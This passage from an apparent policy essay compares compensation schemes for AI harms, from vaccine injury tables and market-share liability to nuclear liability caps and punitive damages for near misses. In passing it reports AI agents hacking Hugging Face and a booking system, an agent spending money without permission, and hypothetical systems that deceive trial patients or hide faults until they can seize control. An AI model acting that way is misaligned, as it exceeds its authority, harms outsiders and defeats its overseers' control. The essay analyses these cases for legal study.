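The sum per person sends the money to the group the tool harmed and gives private lawyers a reason to look for biased tools when regulators don't. But 99 percent of the recipients lost nothing, and the rest get 1 percent of their loss. Sending out small payments is also expensive. The administrator in *Bartz* estimated its costs at about $15 million, or $31 per book. At that rate, administration would use up more than three-quarters of each $40 payment, although a simpler system without ownership disputes should cost less. If only 10 percent of people claimed and the company kept the rest, it would pay $2 million for $20 million of harm. A larger sum would attract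 more claims, but $1,000 each would come to $500 million, 25 times the harm.

Federal courts may also refuse to hear such cases if the plaintiff has no injury in fact, which California's chatbot law requires too. Foley's *BIPA in Review* describes a woman who sued Clearview under the Illinois law. The Seventh Circuit held that she had no such injury, so her case went back to an Illinois court. Someone with a 1 percent chance of having lost an interview could face the same obstacle.

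A payment to a public body costs much less to administer, and $20 million could pay for real help where $40 checks could not. American courts can already give money left over from class actions to a related charity, and any final balance in *Bartz* could go the same way if the court agreed. But the money might do little for the people affected. Politicians could cut the job service's ordinary budget by $20 million, and a body that relied on these payments might become reluctant to criticize the companies that paid.

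A fine is probably the best deterrent of the three. A regulator can demand data from every employer that uses the tool, order the developer to fix it, and set a fine that allows for the cases the regulator misses, as the $80 million in the table does. But a fine deters nobody if the regulator doesn't act. The right amount is also uncertain, because other applicants may have received the 5,000 interviews, which would make the loss to society smaller than the loss to older people.

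A fine based on the estimated total harm seems the most sensible choice for a slightly biased tool, with part of the money reserved for services that the affected group uses. Payments to individuals make more sense when each person's likely loss is large enough to justify the cost of finding them.

Even this approach is difficult when AI makes public information worse. If a chatbot gives two million people the wrong voter registration deadline and some of them miss the real one, there may be no list of who read the answer, and a lost vote has no market price. The wider effect, a slight loss of trust in election information, has no natural unit. In the United States, a fine for the false statement itself might also violate free speech protections.

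Legislators would be more likely to succeed with a fixed penalty for breaching a duty that an inspector can check, such as correcting a reported error within two days. They could give the money to election offices to send every household the right date.

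## Vaccine injuries and untraceable AI harms: compensation without proof of cause

Some victims know how badly they are hurt but can't show what hurt them. A child may have a seizure two days after a vaccination, and often no test can show whether the vaccine caused it. Most tariffs don't help, because they fix the sum but leave the victim to prove the cause. The US Vaccine Injury Compensation Program instead fixes in advance what counts as proof of cause, and values most losses individually.

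### How the vaccine program works

Congress created the program in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove most manufacturers out of the American market. Anyone who believes a covered vaccine injured them must claim from a fund before suing the manufacturer. The money comes from a federal tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, or 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a measles, mumps and rubella shot. Manufacturers pay the tax and presumably recover it in their prices.

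Special masters, who act as judges, decide vaccine injury claims at the US Court of Federal Claims. The defendant is the health secretary, not the manufacturer or the doctor. The injury must have lasted more than six months, killed the victim, or required both surgery and a hospital stay.

Claimants can rely on a table of injuries and time windows, which includes these entries:

| Vaccine | Injury | When the first symptom must appear |
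|---|---|---|
| Tetanus | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Within 4 hours |
| Most injected vaccines | Shoulder injury from the injection | Within 48 hours |
| Whooping cough | Brain inflammation or dysfunction | Within 72 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Brain inflammation or dysfunction | 5 to 15 days |
| Rotavirus | A type of bowel blockage | 1 to 21 days |
| Seasonal flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis | 3 to 42 days |

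If a case matches an entry, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury. The government can defeat the claim only by proving that something else did.

People with other injuries, or whose symptoms began outside the window, can still claim, but they must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused their injury. They need a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of events from the vaccine to the injury, and suitable timing. In practice, each side hires medical experts, as in an ordinary lawsuit.

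A successful claimant receives medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. For a death, the fund pays a flat $250,000. Congress set both figures in 1986 without tying them to inflation, and $250,000 then bought about as much as $750,000 does today. The fund also pays the legal fees of most people who lose, if they had a reasonable basis for claiming.

### Claims, awards and waiting times

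The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that runs the program, had counted more than 28,000 claims by mid-2025. About 12,000 of the roughly 25,000 resolved claims, or 48 percent, had led to compensation. The program had paid out more than $5 billion. Since 2006 it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed.

About 60 percent of these awards came from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine was the cause, so the number of awards is not a count of vaccine injuries.

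The law gives a special master 240 days to decide a claim, but most claims take longer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2014 that claims filed since 1999 had taken an average of five and a half years. Part of that delay came from more than 5,000 autism claims that had to wait for the outcome of test cases. Other claims have commonly taken two years or more, partly because the law allows only eight special masters.

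Critics also object to the old payment limits and to the deadline, which for most claimants is three years from the first symptom. Government lawyers often fight claims hard, although Congress wanted a quick and generous alternative to court. Defenders reply that nearly half of claimants win something without proving that anyone was careless, and that few could have afforded to sue a drug company. The program is probably better than litigation for most people, but the table speeds up a claim only if the injury clearly fits it.

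Claims over COVID-19 vaccines went to a separate federal program that had no table of injuries for them. Claimants had one year to apply, received no help with legal fees and needed "compelling" scientific evidence. By late 2025, the program had compensated a few dozen of the roughly 14,000 people who had filed COVID-19 claims. Many claims were rejected because they missed the deadline or lacked medical records, so the absence of a table only partly explains the low number of awards.

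The table is open to political pressure. In 2017 the health department added shoulder injuries, which are usually caused by a badly placed needle, and they soon made up about half of new claims. The department later adopted a rule removing them, arguing that the program was meant to cover harm from vaccines, not poor technique. The next administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. An AI table would lead to similar disputes if developers had to pay for mistakes by the businesses that use their systems.

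### Why the table works for vaccines

The table depends on good evidence about how often an illness follows a vaccine and how often it occurs anyway. Guillain-Barré syndrome affects roughly 15 people in a million each year, so about 1.6 in a million would develop it in any 40-day period without a flu shot. US health officials estimate that the shot adds one or two cases per million doses, if it adds any.

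The chance that the vaccine caused a particular case in the window is therefore:

Chance = extra cases / (extra cases + cases expected anyway)

With one extra case, this is 1 / 2.6, or 38 percent, and with two it is 2 / 3.6, or 56 percent. A court that required more than 50 percent might reject all of these claims, but the program pays them all. It accepts compensating some people whose illness was a coincidence, because nobody can tell which ones they are.

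The short window keeps this overpayment small. With a full-year window, about 15 coincidental cases per million would qualify, and the chance that the vaccine had caused any given qualifying case would be between 6 and 12 percent.

Epidemiology, the study of disease patterns in populations, can also show that an injury does not belong in the table. Large studies had found no link between vaccines and autism by the time special masters heard the autism test cases. The special masters rejected all of those cases in 2009 and 2010.

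Vaccines suit this method because clinics must record the manufacturer and batch of each dose, the plausible injuries are few, and millions of people get nearly the same product. AI systems vary much more in all of these respects.

Some AI systems leave excellent records. A robotaxi logs its drive, and an AI agent that spends money leaves a transaction record. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes OpenAI's agent Operator reportedly spending someone's money without permission, which would be easy to trace. But the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually has no record of what people do with it.

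A program that sets insulin doses can cause only a few kinds of injury, but a general assistant can cause too many to list, since it could give bad medical advice or delete a company's files.

Statistical testing is also harder when a developer changes its model every few weeks. People who are already lonely or depressed may use companion chatbots more, so a higher rate of illness among users would not prove that the chatbots caused it. However, developers have an advantage over vaccine researchers because they can give an update to a random half of their users and compare the two groups. They already run such experiments to see which version people prefer.

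A table could therefore work for narrow medical uses. Suppose a hospital program marks a brain scan as clear, and a radiologist later finds a bleed that was visible on it. The law could presume that the missed warning caused any worsening over the next 24 hours, unless the program's vendor proved otherwise. The scan and the program's output would be on file, and researchers could measure how much such delays usually affect patients' outcomes.

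Drafters would need more data before trying anything broader. The Secure AI Development Act, a US Senate proposal described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. Voluntary reports would help identify new kinds of injury, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how often injuries occur, because the companies with the most incidents have the most reason not to report them.

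### Proposed funds for AI harms

An AI compensation fund could pay victims without a fixed table of damages, and scholars have proposed several such funds. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi, 2020) models its fund on the guarantee schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. A 2024 design for a European fund focuses on personal injury. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Ha-Chi Tran, 2026) compares vaccine, nuclear, financial and environmental schemes and suggests combining several of their features, but does not propose a particular fund.

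| Proposal | Who pays in | Who can claim | What evidence they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI guarantee schemes (2020) | AI companies, in advance and preferably by compulsion | People whose lawsuits would fail because the harm was unforeseeable, or would be too costly or complex | Grounds for an award; the proposal sets no detailed test |
| European fund (2024) | Providers of high-risk AI systems, or distributors if the provider is outside the EU | People with physical or mental injuries, and close relatives after a death | That a high-risk AI system caused the injury, but not that it was defective |
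| Layered arrangement (2026) | Private insurers and pooled funds, possibly with states as a backstop | People outside the AI company, including those in other countries | No proof of fault, but a link to an AI incident that somebody would have to define |

The 2020 proposal would divide the schemes by sector and place them in existing agencies, so a health regulator would handle medical AI. Claimants would give up the right to sue when they accepted an award. This resembles the vaccine program, but the proposal lacks the table and the test for causation that make vaccine claims easy. Fund officials would therefore have to investigate why each system behaved as it did, an expensive question that victims can't answer in court.

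It also discusses the legal scholar Tracy Pearl's proposal for a narrower fund, which would cover crashes involving self-driving cars. Buyers and sellers would both pay a tax on each car. Manufacturers that chose to join would have to share safety data and take part in programs to improve their designs. This fund is more practical because crashes are easy to identify and the data would help prevent future ones.

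The 2024 design is closer to a tariff because it suggests a list of qualifying injuries. One official would decide simple claims and a panel of three would decide complex ones. The fund would cover only systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as many medical devices and hiring tools. A user who had a breakdown caused by a general chatbot would probably have no claim. Claims for property damage and financial loss would still go to the courts.

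Tran's comparison is more pessimistic. International vaccine schemes during the pandemic could pay people even in countries with weak courts, but governments had asked people to take those vaccines for everyone's benefit. Tran objects to making taxpayers cover losses from commercial AI, though this objection is weaker where the state is closely involved, for example when it uses an AI system itself or lets a company test one under relaxed rules. Nuclear operators can share the cost of a large accident through a common pool, but there are few of them and regulators know who they are. An AI supply chain may include a foreign developer and a small local company that couldn't pay for one serious injury.

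New Zealand's accident compensation scheme covers almost every accidental physical injury, whatever caused it, so someone hurt by a robot there need not prove that AI was involved. In return, they generally can't sue for compensation. The scheme leaves out property damage and many purely psychological injuries. Employers, workers and vehicle owners help fund it through levies.

### Dividing the bill by market share

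Courts have sometimes made companies pay without proof of which one caused the harm. Doctors used to give pregnant women the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a daughter sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it had not made the pills in question. Under this method, called market-share liability, a company may pay for an injury that another company's pills caused, but its total payments should roughly match the harm caused by its own. A company with 30 percent of the market probably made about 30 percent of the harmful pills, and it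 pays 30 percent of every claim.

This arithmetic works only because the pills were chemically identical. Suppose three AI companies have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, and their systems cause $10 million of untraceable harm. If the smallest company's weak safeguards cause 60 percent of that harm, market-share liability charges that company $2 million instead of $6 million, and the two more careful companies pay $8 million for the $4 million of harm they caused.

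The method would work better if several vendors sold the same underlying model and all of their products had the same flaw. It hardly works for open-weight models, because there may be no sales to count, and downloads don't measure use when one person can download a model once and use it a million times.

### Presumptions in the new European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts will presume some of these in certain situations.

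A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.

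More broadly, if a product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that victims can't prove a defect when the developer holds the evidence about training and safety choices. The disclosure rules partly address this problem. The group itself proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems.

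The directive's presumptions depend on a judge's view of each case, whereas the vaccine table lists each injury and how soon after vaccination it must appear. National courts will probably disagree for years about what "excessively difficult" means. The claimant must also know which product to blame. If no company can be held liable, the directive allows member states to compensate victims through special funds, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

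### A known developer and a loss with no listed price

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that OpenAI itself reported its agents' involvement, so a claimant would not need a legal presumption to identify the developer.

The type of loss makes a tariff hard to set here. Suppose a similar break-in costs a company $2 million for investigators and repairs and $5 million in lost business. No schedule of bodily injuries, from Kent's to Spain's, has an entry for either. Drafters could set a fixed payment for each day that a victim's systems are down, but a day offline costs a bank far more than a small charity. They might do better to set a modest minimum payment and let victims recover more if they prove a larger loss.

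The other approaches don't help much either. The 2024 fund excludes financial loss. The European directive lets individuals claim but not companies, and it applies to products on the market, whereas these agents were being tested. A levy on each sale, like the vaccine tax, would raise nothing from a system the developer had not yet sold. The 2020 guarantee scheme is mainly for harm that nobody could foresee, and California claims that this attack was foreseeable.

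California made that claim in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for the attack. The suit could establish what care a developer must take when it tests dangerous abilities, which would help later victims. But any civil penalties would normally go to public funds, so Hugging Face would need its own claim or a settlement to recover its losses.

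The law on such a claim is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, yet no one would be liable. American courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

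Another weakness of negligence is that a developer who took every sensible precaution could owe nothing to someone harmed by its test, even though it was the developer who chose to run it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm outsiders.

Two proposals in Congress differ on whether AI developers who took reasonable care should be liable. The proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers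 responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

The draft CLAIM Act would be much better for a victim in Hugging Face's position, which could concentrate on proving what the agents did and how much that cost. Under the senators' bill, the victim would also have to examine OpenAI's precautions and persuade a court that they were unreasonable. The draft would still need to specify how far a developer's duty extends when a customer has changed the model or told it to do something risky.

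The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law can keep AI companies careful without new safety rules. But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide responsibility between developer and user. In one Australian case, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The man and the developer could plausibly blame each other, since he chose the class but didn't ask for a hack.

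### An unknown attacker with an open-weight model

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The attacker erases their tracks. The hospital loses $1 million, and a patient suffers lasting harm because a scan came too late. Investigators suspect that the attacker relied heavily on AI, but they can't tell which model or even prove that one was used.

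An ordinary claim fails because there is nobody to sue. LawAI, a research institute, told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. The draft CLAIM Act would help only if the victims could identify a developer. The patient would have the same problem under the European directive, and the developer might also escape liability because the directive exempts free and open-source software not supplied as part of a business.

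Market-share liability would require the court to assume that AI was involved and then divide the loss among developers whose models may differ greatly. A table of injuries also fails, because the hospital has no record of exposure to any model and a human attacker could have caused the same damage.

Compensation for hit-and-run accidents is a better precedent for untraceable AI harms. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified or uninsured vehicles. In Germany, motor insurers contribute to the fund according to the number and type of vehicles they cover. The victim has to show that a vehicle caused the injury, but not which one. An AI fund could likewise pay anyone who showed that some AI system had caused the harm.

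Even proving that AI was involved is hard, because an AI-written attack may look just like a human one, whereas a car leaves tire marks and broken glass. If the fund paid only for AI attacks, every victim would have a reason to find AI in the evidence, much as English districts once had a reason to prove that a corpse was not a foreigner's. Investigators would spend money on a question that makes no difference to the patient.

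It would be simpler to compensate victims of all serious cyberattacks and charge AI developers for a share of the total. Statisticians could estimate that share much as epidemiologists study vaccines. Suppose a country had 1,000 serious hospital attacks a year before capable open-weight models became available and 1,400 afterward. If nothing else changed, AI accounts for 400 of the 1,400, or 29 percent. No single victim could win in court with a 29 percent chance that AI was responsible, but developers could reasonably pay 29 percent of the fund's costs.

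The estimate would be rough because other things do change, such as the number of criminals and the quality of hospitals' defenses. Better defenses could hide the harm from AI entirely, while a new criminal gang could make it look worse. The government or cyber insurers would have to cover the other 71 percent, as the treasury did in Islamic law when someone was killed in a crowd and nobody could identify the killer.

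A schedule would then be useful again for compensating patients. The Dutch fund for victims of violent crime uses a list that grades injuries by severity and sets the payment for each. An attack fund could do the same for patients and leave hospitals to insure their own financial losses, which would keep the cost manageable and direct the money to those who need it most.

Deciding which developers should contribute would be harder. A levy on sales would miss a company that gives its model away and might be impossible to collect from a foreign developer. A levy on rented computing power would reach many users of open models but would also charge a university studying proteins.

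### Making risky companies pay more

A levy that ignores each company's risk is easy to administer but weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose ten AI companies of equal size contribute equally to a fund that covers all the harm they cause. One of them could prevent $20 million of harm a year by spending $5 million on better safeguards, but its own contribution would fall by only $2 million a year because all ten companies would share the saving.

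| How the company pays for harm | What it saves by preventing $20 million of harm | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| In full, for its own harm | $20 million | Buys the safeguards |
| An equal share of the fund's costs | $2 million | Refuses them |
| A levy that reflects half of its improvement | $11 million | Buys them |

With equal contributions, the company pays the whole cost of the safeguards but gets only a tenth of the savings, and the others get the rest. In the last row, the fund recognizes only half of the improvement and reduces the company's own charge by $10 million. The company also gets a tenth of the remaining $10 million, because the fund's total costs fall. So a risk-rated levy can be quite inaccurate and still lead to the right decision.

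The vaccine tax has no such adjustment, so a manufacturer pays 75 cents per disease whether its vaccine is unusually safe or unusually risky. Regulators limit the damage by reviewing vaccines before sale and monitoring them afterward. In 1999 a manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine after officials found that it was causing bowel blockages. Governments have much less control over AI systems, so an AI levy would have to do more to deter harm.

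*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* strongly favors risk-based contributions for this reason, though it accepts that flat ones are simpler and more transparent. American bank regulators likewise began charging riskier banks more for deposit insurance in the 1990s. But they had decades of bank failures to learn from, and a bank's accounts show much of its risk, whereas a new AI model has no track record.

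Charging companies for past incidents also gives them a reason to hide incidents. To discourage this, the fund could charge far more for a concealed incident than for one reported promptly. If investigators later identified a careless company, the fund could also recover its payments from that company, as the 2024 design suggests.

None of these measures works for harm that nobody traces, because there is no incident to put on a company's record. For that part of the levy, inspectors would have to judge what a company did before the harm occurred: how good its model is at hacking, whether it tested for misuse before release, how easily users can remove the safeguards, and whether it can withdraw a dangerous version. A developer that releases a powerful model's weights can't withdraw them, so it should probably pay more than one that keeps the same model on its own servers and can cut off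 an attacker.

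## Nuclear accidents and AI catastrophes: harms larger than anyone can pay

A risk-based levy deters companies only if they can afford to pay for the harm they cause. If an AI system helped someone release a new disease that killed a million people, a tariff of $1 million per death would come to $1 trillion. Harm of this kind has no practical upper limit. The closest precedent is nuclear power, because in the 1950s the US Congress had to decide who would pay for an accident that could bankrupt any electricity company.

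### How the United States would pay for a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes a reactor's owner liable for damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most legal defenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes where the money would come from if one reactor failed:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
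| Private insurance | The insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, at $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No set amount |

Insurance for the first layer is fairly cheap. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. Owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident uses up the first, and then they all pay, however well they run their own plants. The law caps payments at $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years and some victims could wait a long time.

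The Act caps total liability but sets no tariff, leaving courts to value each injury. It does provide for a shortage of money, which the parties to the Clearview settlement had to handle by negotiation. Before payments can exceed 15 percent of the funds, a federal court must approve a plan that sets which claims are paid first. The owners owe nothing above the cap. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from.

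No American accident has reached the second layer. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which cost the insurers about $71 million. The insurers were already giving families money for living expenses when the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave, and some families later sent back what they hadn't spent. The lawsuits continued until 2003.

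Three reactors released radiation in the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and the Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public have exceeded $90 billion. The Japanese government had to help pay. For a similar accident in the United States, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums. A company with ten reactors elsewhere in the country would owe about $5 billion, and Congress would still have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more in damages.

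### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims have a guaranteed source of money and that the system has cost taxpayers little.

Free insurance is worth something even in years without a claim, so the low cost so far doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose an accident at one reactor costs $90 billion, of which about $74 billion is above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is one in a million each year, the free cover is worth about $74,000 a year to the owner, a small fraction of the ordinary premium. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cover is worth about $7.4 million a year, almost seven times the premium. The cap is a subsidy in both cases, but whether it is large enough to matter depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

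Even without the cap, a company worth $10 billion couldn't pay $90 billion, so victims may well get more from the shared $16.3 billion pool. However, the owner whose reactor fails pays the same retrospective premium as every other owner. That is a weak penalty for causing the accident, although the owner also loses an expensive plant. The United States relies mainly on licensing and inspection to keep reactors safe.

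Law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the nuclear model would suit AI badly. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that capping liability makes sense only if its main purpose is to compensate people, and that AI liability should mainly reduce risk. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write equivalent rules for the most advanced AI systems. Weil also thinks that strict safety rules almost entirely stifled the nuclear industry.

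### Why a developer ignores losses it could never pay

A person or company that owes more than its assets and insurance can cover is judgment-proof. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains how this affects behavior. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they would lose everything either way. They may therefore take too little care, or do something too risky to be justified.

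Suppose an AI developer's system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. At $1 million per death, the developer would owe $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. If it has $100 billion in assets and no insurance, it can pay at most a tenth of what it would owe, so it expects to pay only $10 million a year. It will refuse to spend $20 million a year to remove the risk, even though society would gain a net $80 million a year.

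Raising the tariff doesn't help:

| Tariff per death | Total owed for a million deaths | Expected loss per year at that price | What the developer expects to pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $1 trillion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $10 million | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

Kaplow and Shavell's argument that an average sum can deter as well as an exact one fails here because it depends on the injurer paying. At $1 million per death, the first 100,000 deaths would use up everything the developer has, so it would gain nothing financially from an emergency shutdown system that reduced the toll from a million to 200,000.

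The figure of $100 billion is probably too high. Much of an AI company's value comes from investors' hopes of future profit, and few investors would still have those hopes after a catastrophe.

Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose safeguards costing $8 million a year would halve the risk, a benefit to society of $50 million. Under strict liability, the developer wouldn't buy them, because they would cut its expected payment of $10 million by only $5 million. Under negligence, if courts considered the safeguards reasonable care, a developer that bought them would owe nothing and so would save the full $10 million.

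This is awkward for people who want strict liability specifically for catastrophes. But negligence works better only if courts can tell which safeguards are reasonable and those safeguards cost less than $10 million. Weil doubts that courts would ask whether a developer should have released its system at all. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. In an AI case, they might similarly check only whether the developer ran the usual tests.

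### When nobody is left to pay or be paid

In the extreme case of human extinction, there would be no victims left to bring a claim, no court and no company, so the developer would expect to pay nothing, however high the tariff. The legal system could also stop working after a catastrophe that many people survived.

Weil discusses such a gamble in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A company has an even chance of making $100 billion, for an expected profit of $50 billion, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its owners would die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but their deaths are a tiny part of the loss.

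If a tariff is used to price the gamble, the result depends on the amount set per life. At $1 million for each of eight billion people, extinction would cost $8 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of it is then an expected loss of $8 billion, a sixth of the company's expected profit. At roughly $10 million per life, the value that the interviewer says US agencies use, the expected loss is $80 billion and the gamble looks bad. Neither total includes the people who would never be born. An amount chosen to compensate individual families seems a poor basis for deciding whether anyone may take this risk.

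### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks when their systems cause smaller harms. Suppose a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. The system can't find enough willing patients, so it tricks people into joining, and some of them become seriously ill. Neither the system's developer nor the drug company wanted this. A more capable system with the same fault might have hidden the fault until it could do far more damage.

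Ordinary damages would cover only what the patients lost. Weil would add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that the developer risked. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for one victim's share:

Punitive damages = *N* × (*C*ᵥ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ᵥ / *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged by what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.
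- *C*ᵥ is this victim's ordinary damages, and *C*ₜ is the total ordinary damages the developer should have expected its system to cause.
- *E*ᵥ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk, *E*ᵥ is 1. If it cuts the risk by only 10 percent, *E*ᵥ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average for all the injuries that courts can compensate.

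Suppose the system in the drug trial also had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, so *N* is $100 million. It injures 20 patients, who lose $500,000 each, and the developer should have expected about $10 million of such harm. If the injuries are equally related to the larger risk, each patient gets 5 percent of *N*, or $5 million, on top of the $500,000. The developer pays $100 million in punitive damages in total, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

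The formula also has to account for the chance that the system injures nobody. If the system had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring these patients, the developer should have expected $1 million of ordinary harm. Each patient's punitive damages then rise to $50 million, for a total of $1 billion, to make up for the nine times in ten when nobody sues. Weil suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ by counting the harm the system actually did, but in this example that would charge the developer only a tenth of the right amount.

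American law is one obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer that followed normal practice may have shown neither. A statute could remove that requirement, but the Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages. The Supreme Court has suggested that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the awards in the example are ten and a hundred times the ordinary damages.

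Juries would also have to estimate *N*, although experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risk from AI. Weil replies that the estimates can be noisy as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Regulators would need to know even more, since they have to decide both how large the risk is and what developers should do about it. Weil's reply is reasonable for random error, but if most jurors think extinction is science fiction, awards will be consistently too low.

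A fixed formula could reduce the disagreement. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a checklist of ways an AI system might be dangerous, with damages multiplied for each one that applies. If each item doubled the award, five items would turn $1 million in damages into $32 million. This is close to a tariff for near misses. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and points out that an item such as self-improvement can apply only in part. Still, Weil would support a statutory formula that tracked the risk well and used inputs that juries could estimate.

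The most serious problem is that near misses may be too rare. Weil estimates that punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable loss if 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, but only ten times larger if ten happen. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. If that is all a developer can pay, punitive damages could cover a $10 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 near misses, but only a $100 billion one with ten. That is a tenth of the cost of a million deaths at $1 million each.

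Extinction is much harder to cover. If a one-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected cost of $8 billion, a developer that can pay at most $10 billion would face expected damages that high only if its system had at least an 80 percent chance of causing a near miss. Few developers would release a system that unreliable. A system that behaved well until it could seize control might cause no near misses.

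Developers could also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this danger in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and says the formula should therefore give heavy weight to *E*ᵥ. That helps only if juries can tell which precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Why an exclusive tariff would block this

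Weil's mechanism works only if victims can collect more than they lost. Suppose legislators set a tariff of $500,000 for the kind of illness the 20 patients suffered and made it the exclusive remedy. The patients would receive $10 million in total, the right amount to compensate them. But the court could not add the $100 million, so the developer would pay nothing for the risk to everyone else. It would also have little reason to fear an investigation into how its system deceived people, because the findings wouldn't change the amount it owed.

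A ceiling would have the same effect if it limited the total award. A floor would not, since a victim could take the listed sum and still seek punitive damages. Legislators who wanted certainty about compensation could make the tariff the only compensation for the patient's own loss while keeping punitive damages available, but they would need to say so clearly. Weil warns that judges sometimes read a new regulatory scheme as replacing tort claims, and recommends a clause that expressly preserves them.

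### Insurance, state backing and licensing

Compulsory insurance is another response to the judgment-proof problem. Under strict liability, a developer required to insure against all the harm it might cause would pay a premium based on the full expected loss, including the part it could not pay itself. Without that requirement, it has little reason to buy so much coverage. In Shavell's example, a person has $30,000 in assets and a possible liability of $100,000, so seven-tenths of the premium for full coverage would go toward losses the victim would otherwise bear.

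Weil adds that an insurer can restrain an executive who doesn't believe in catastrophic risk. But this works only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its reactor. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its staff, the company may spend less on training than it would have with its own $200 million at stake. Unless AI insurers have reliable tests of dangerous behavior, compulsory insurance could make developers less careful.

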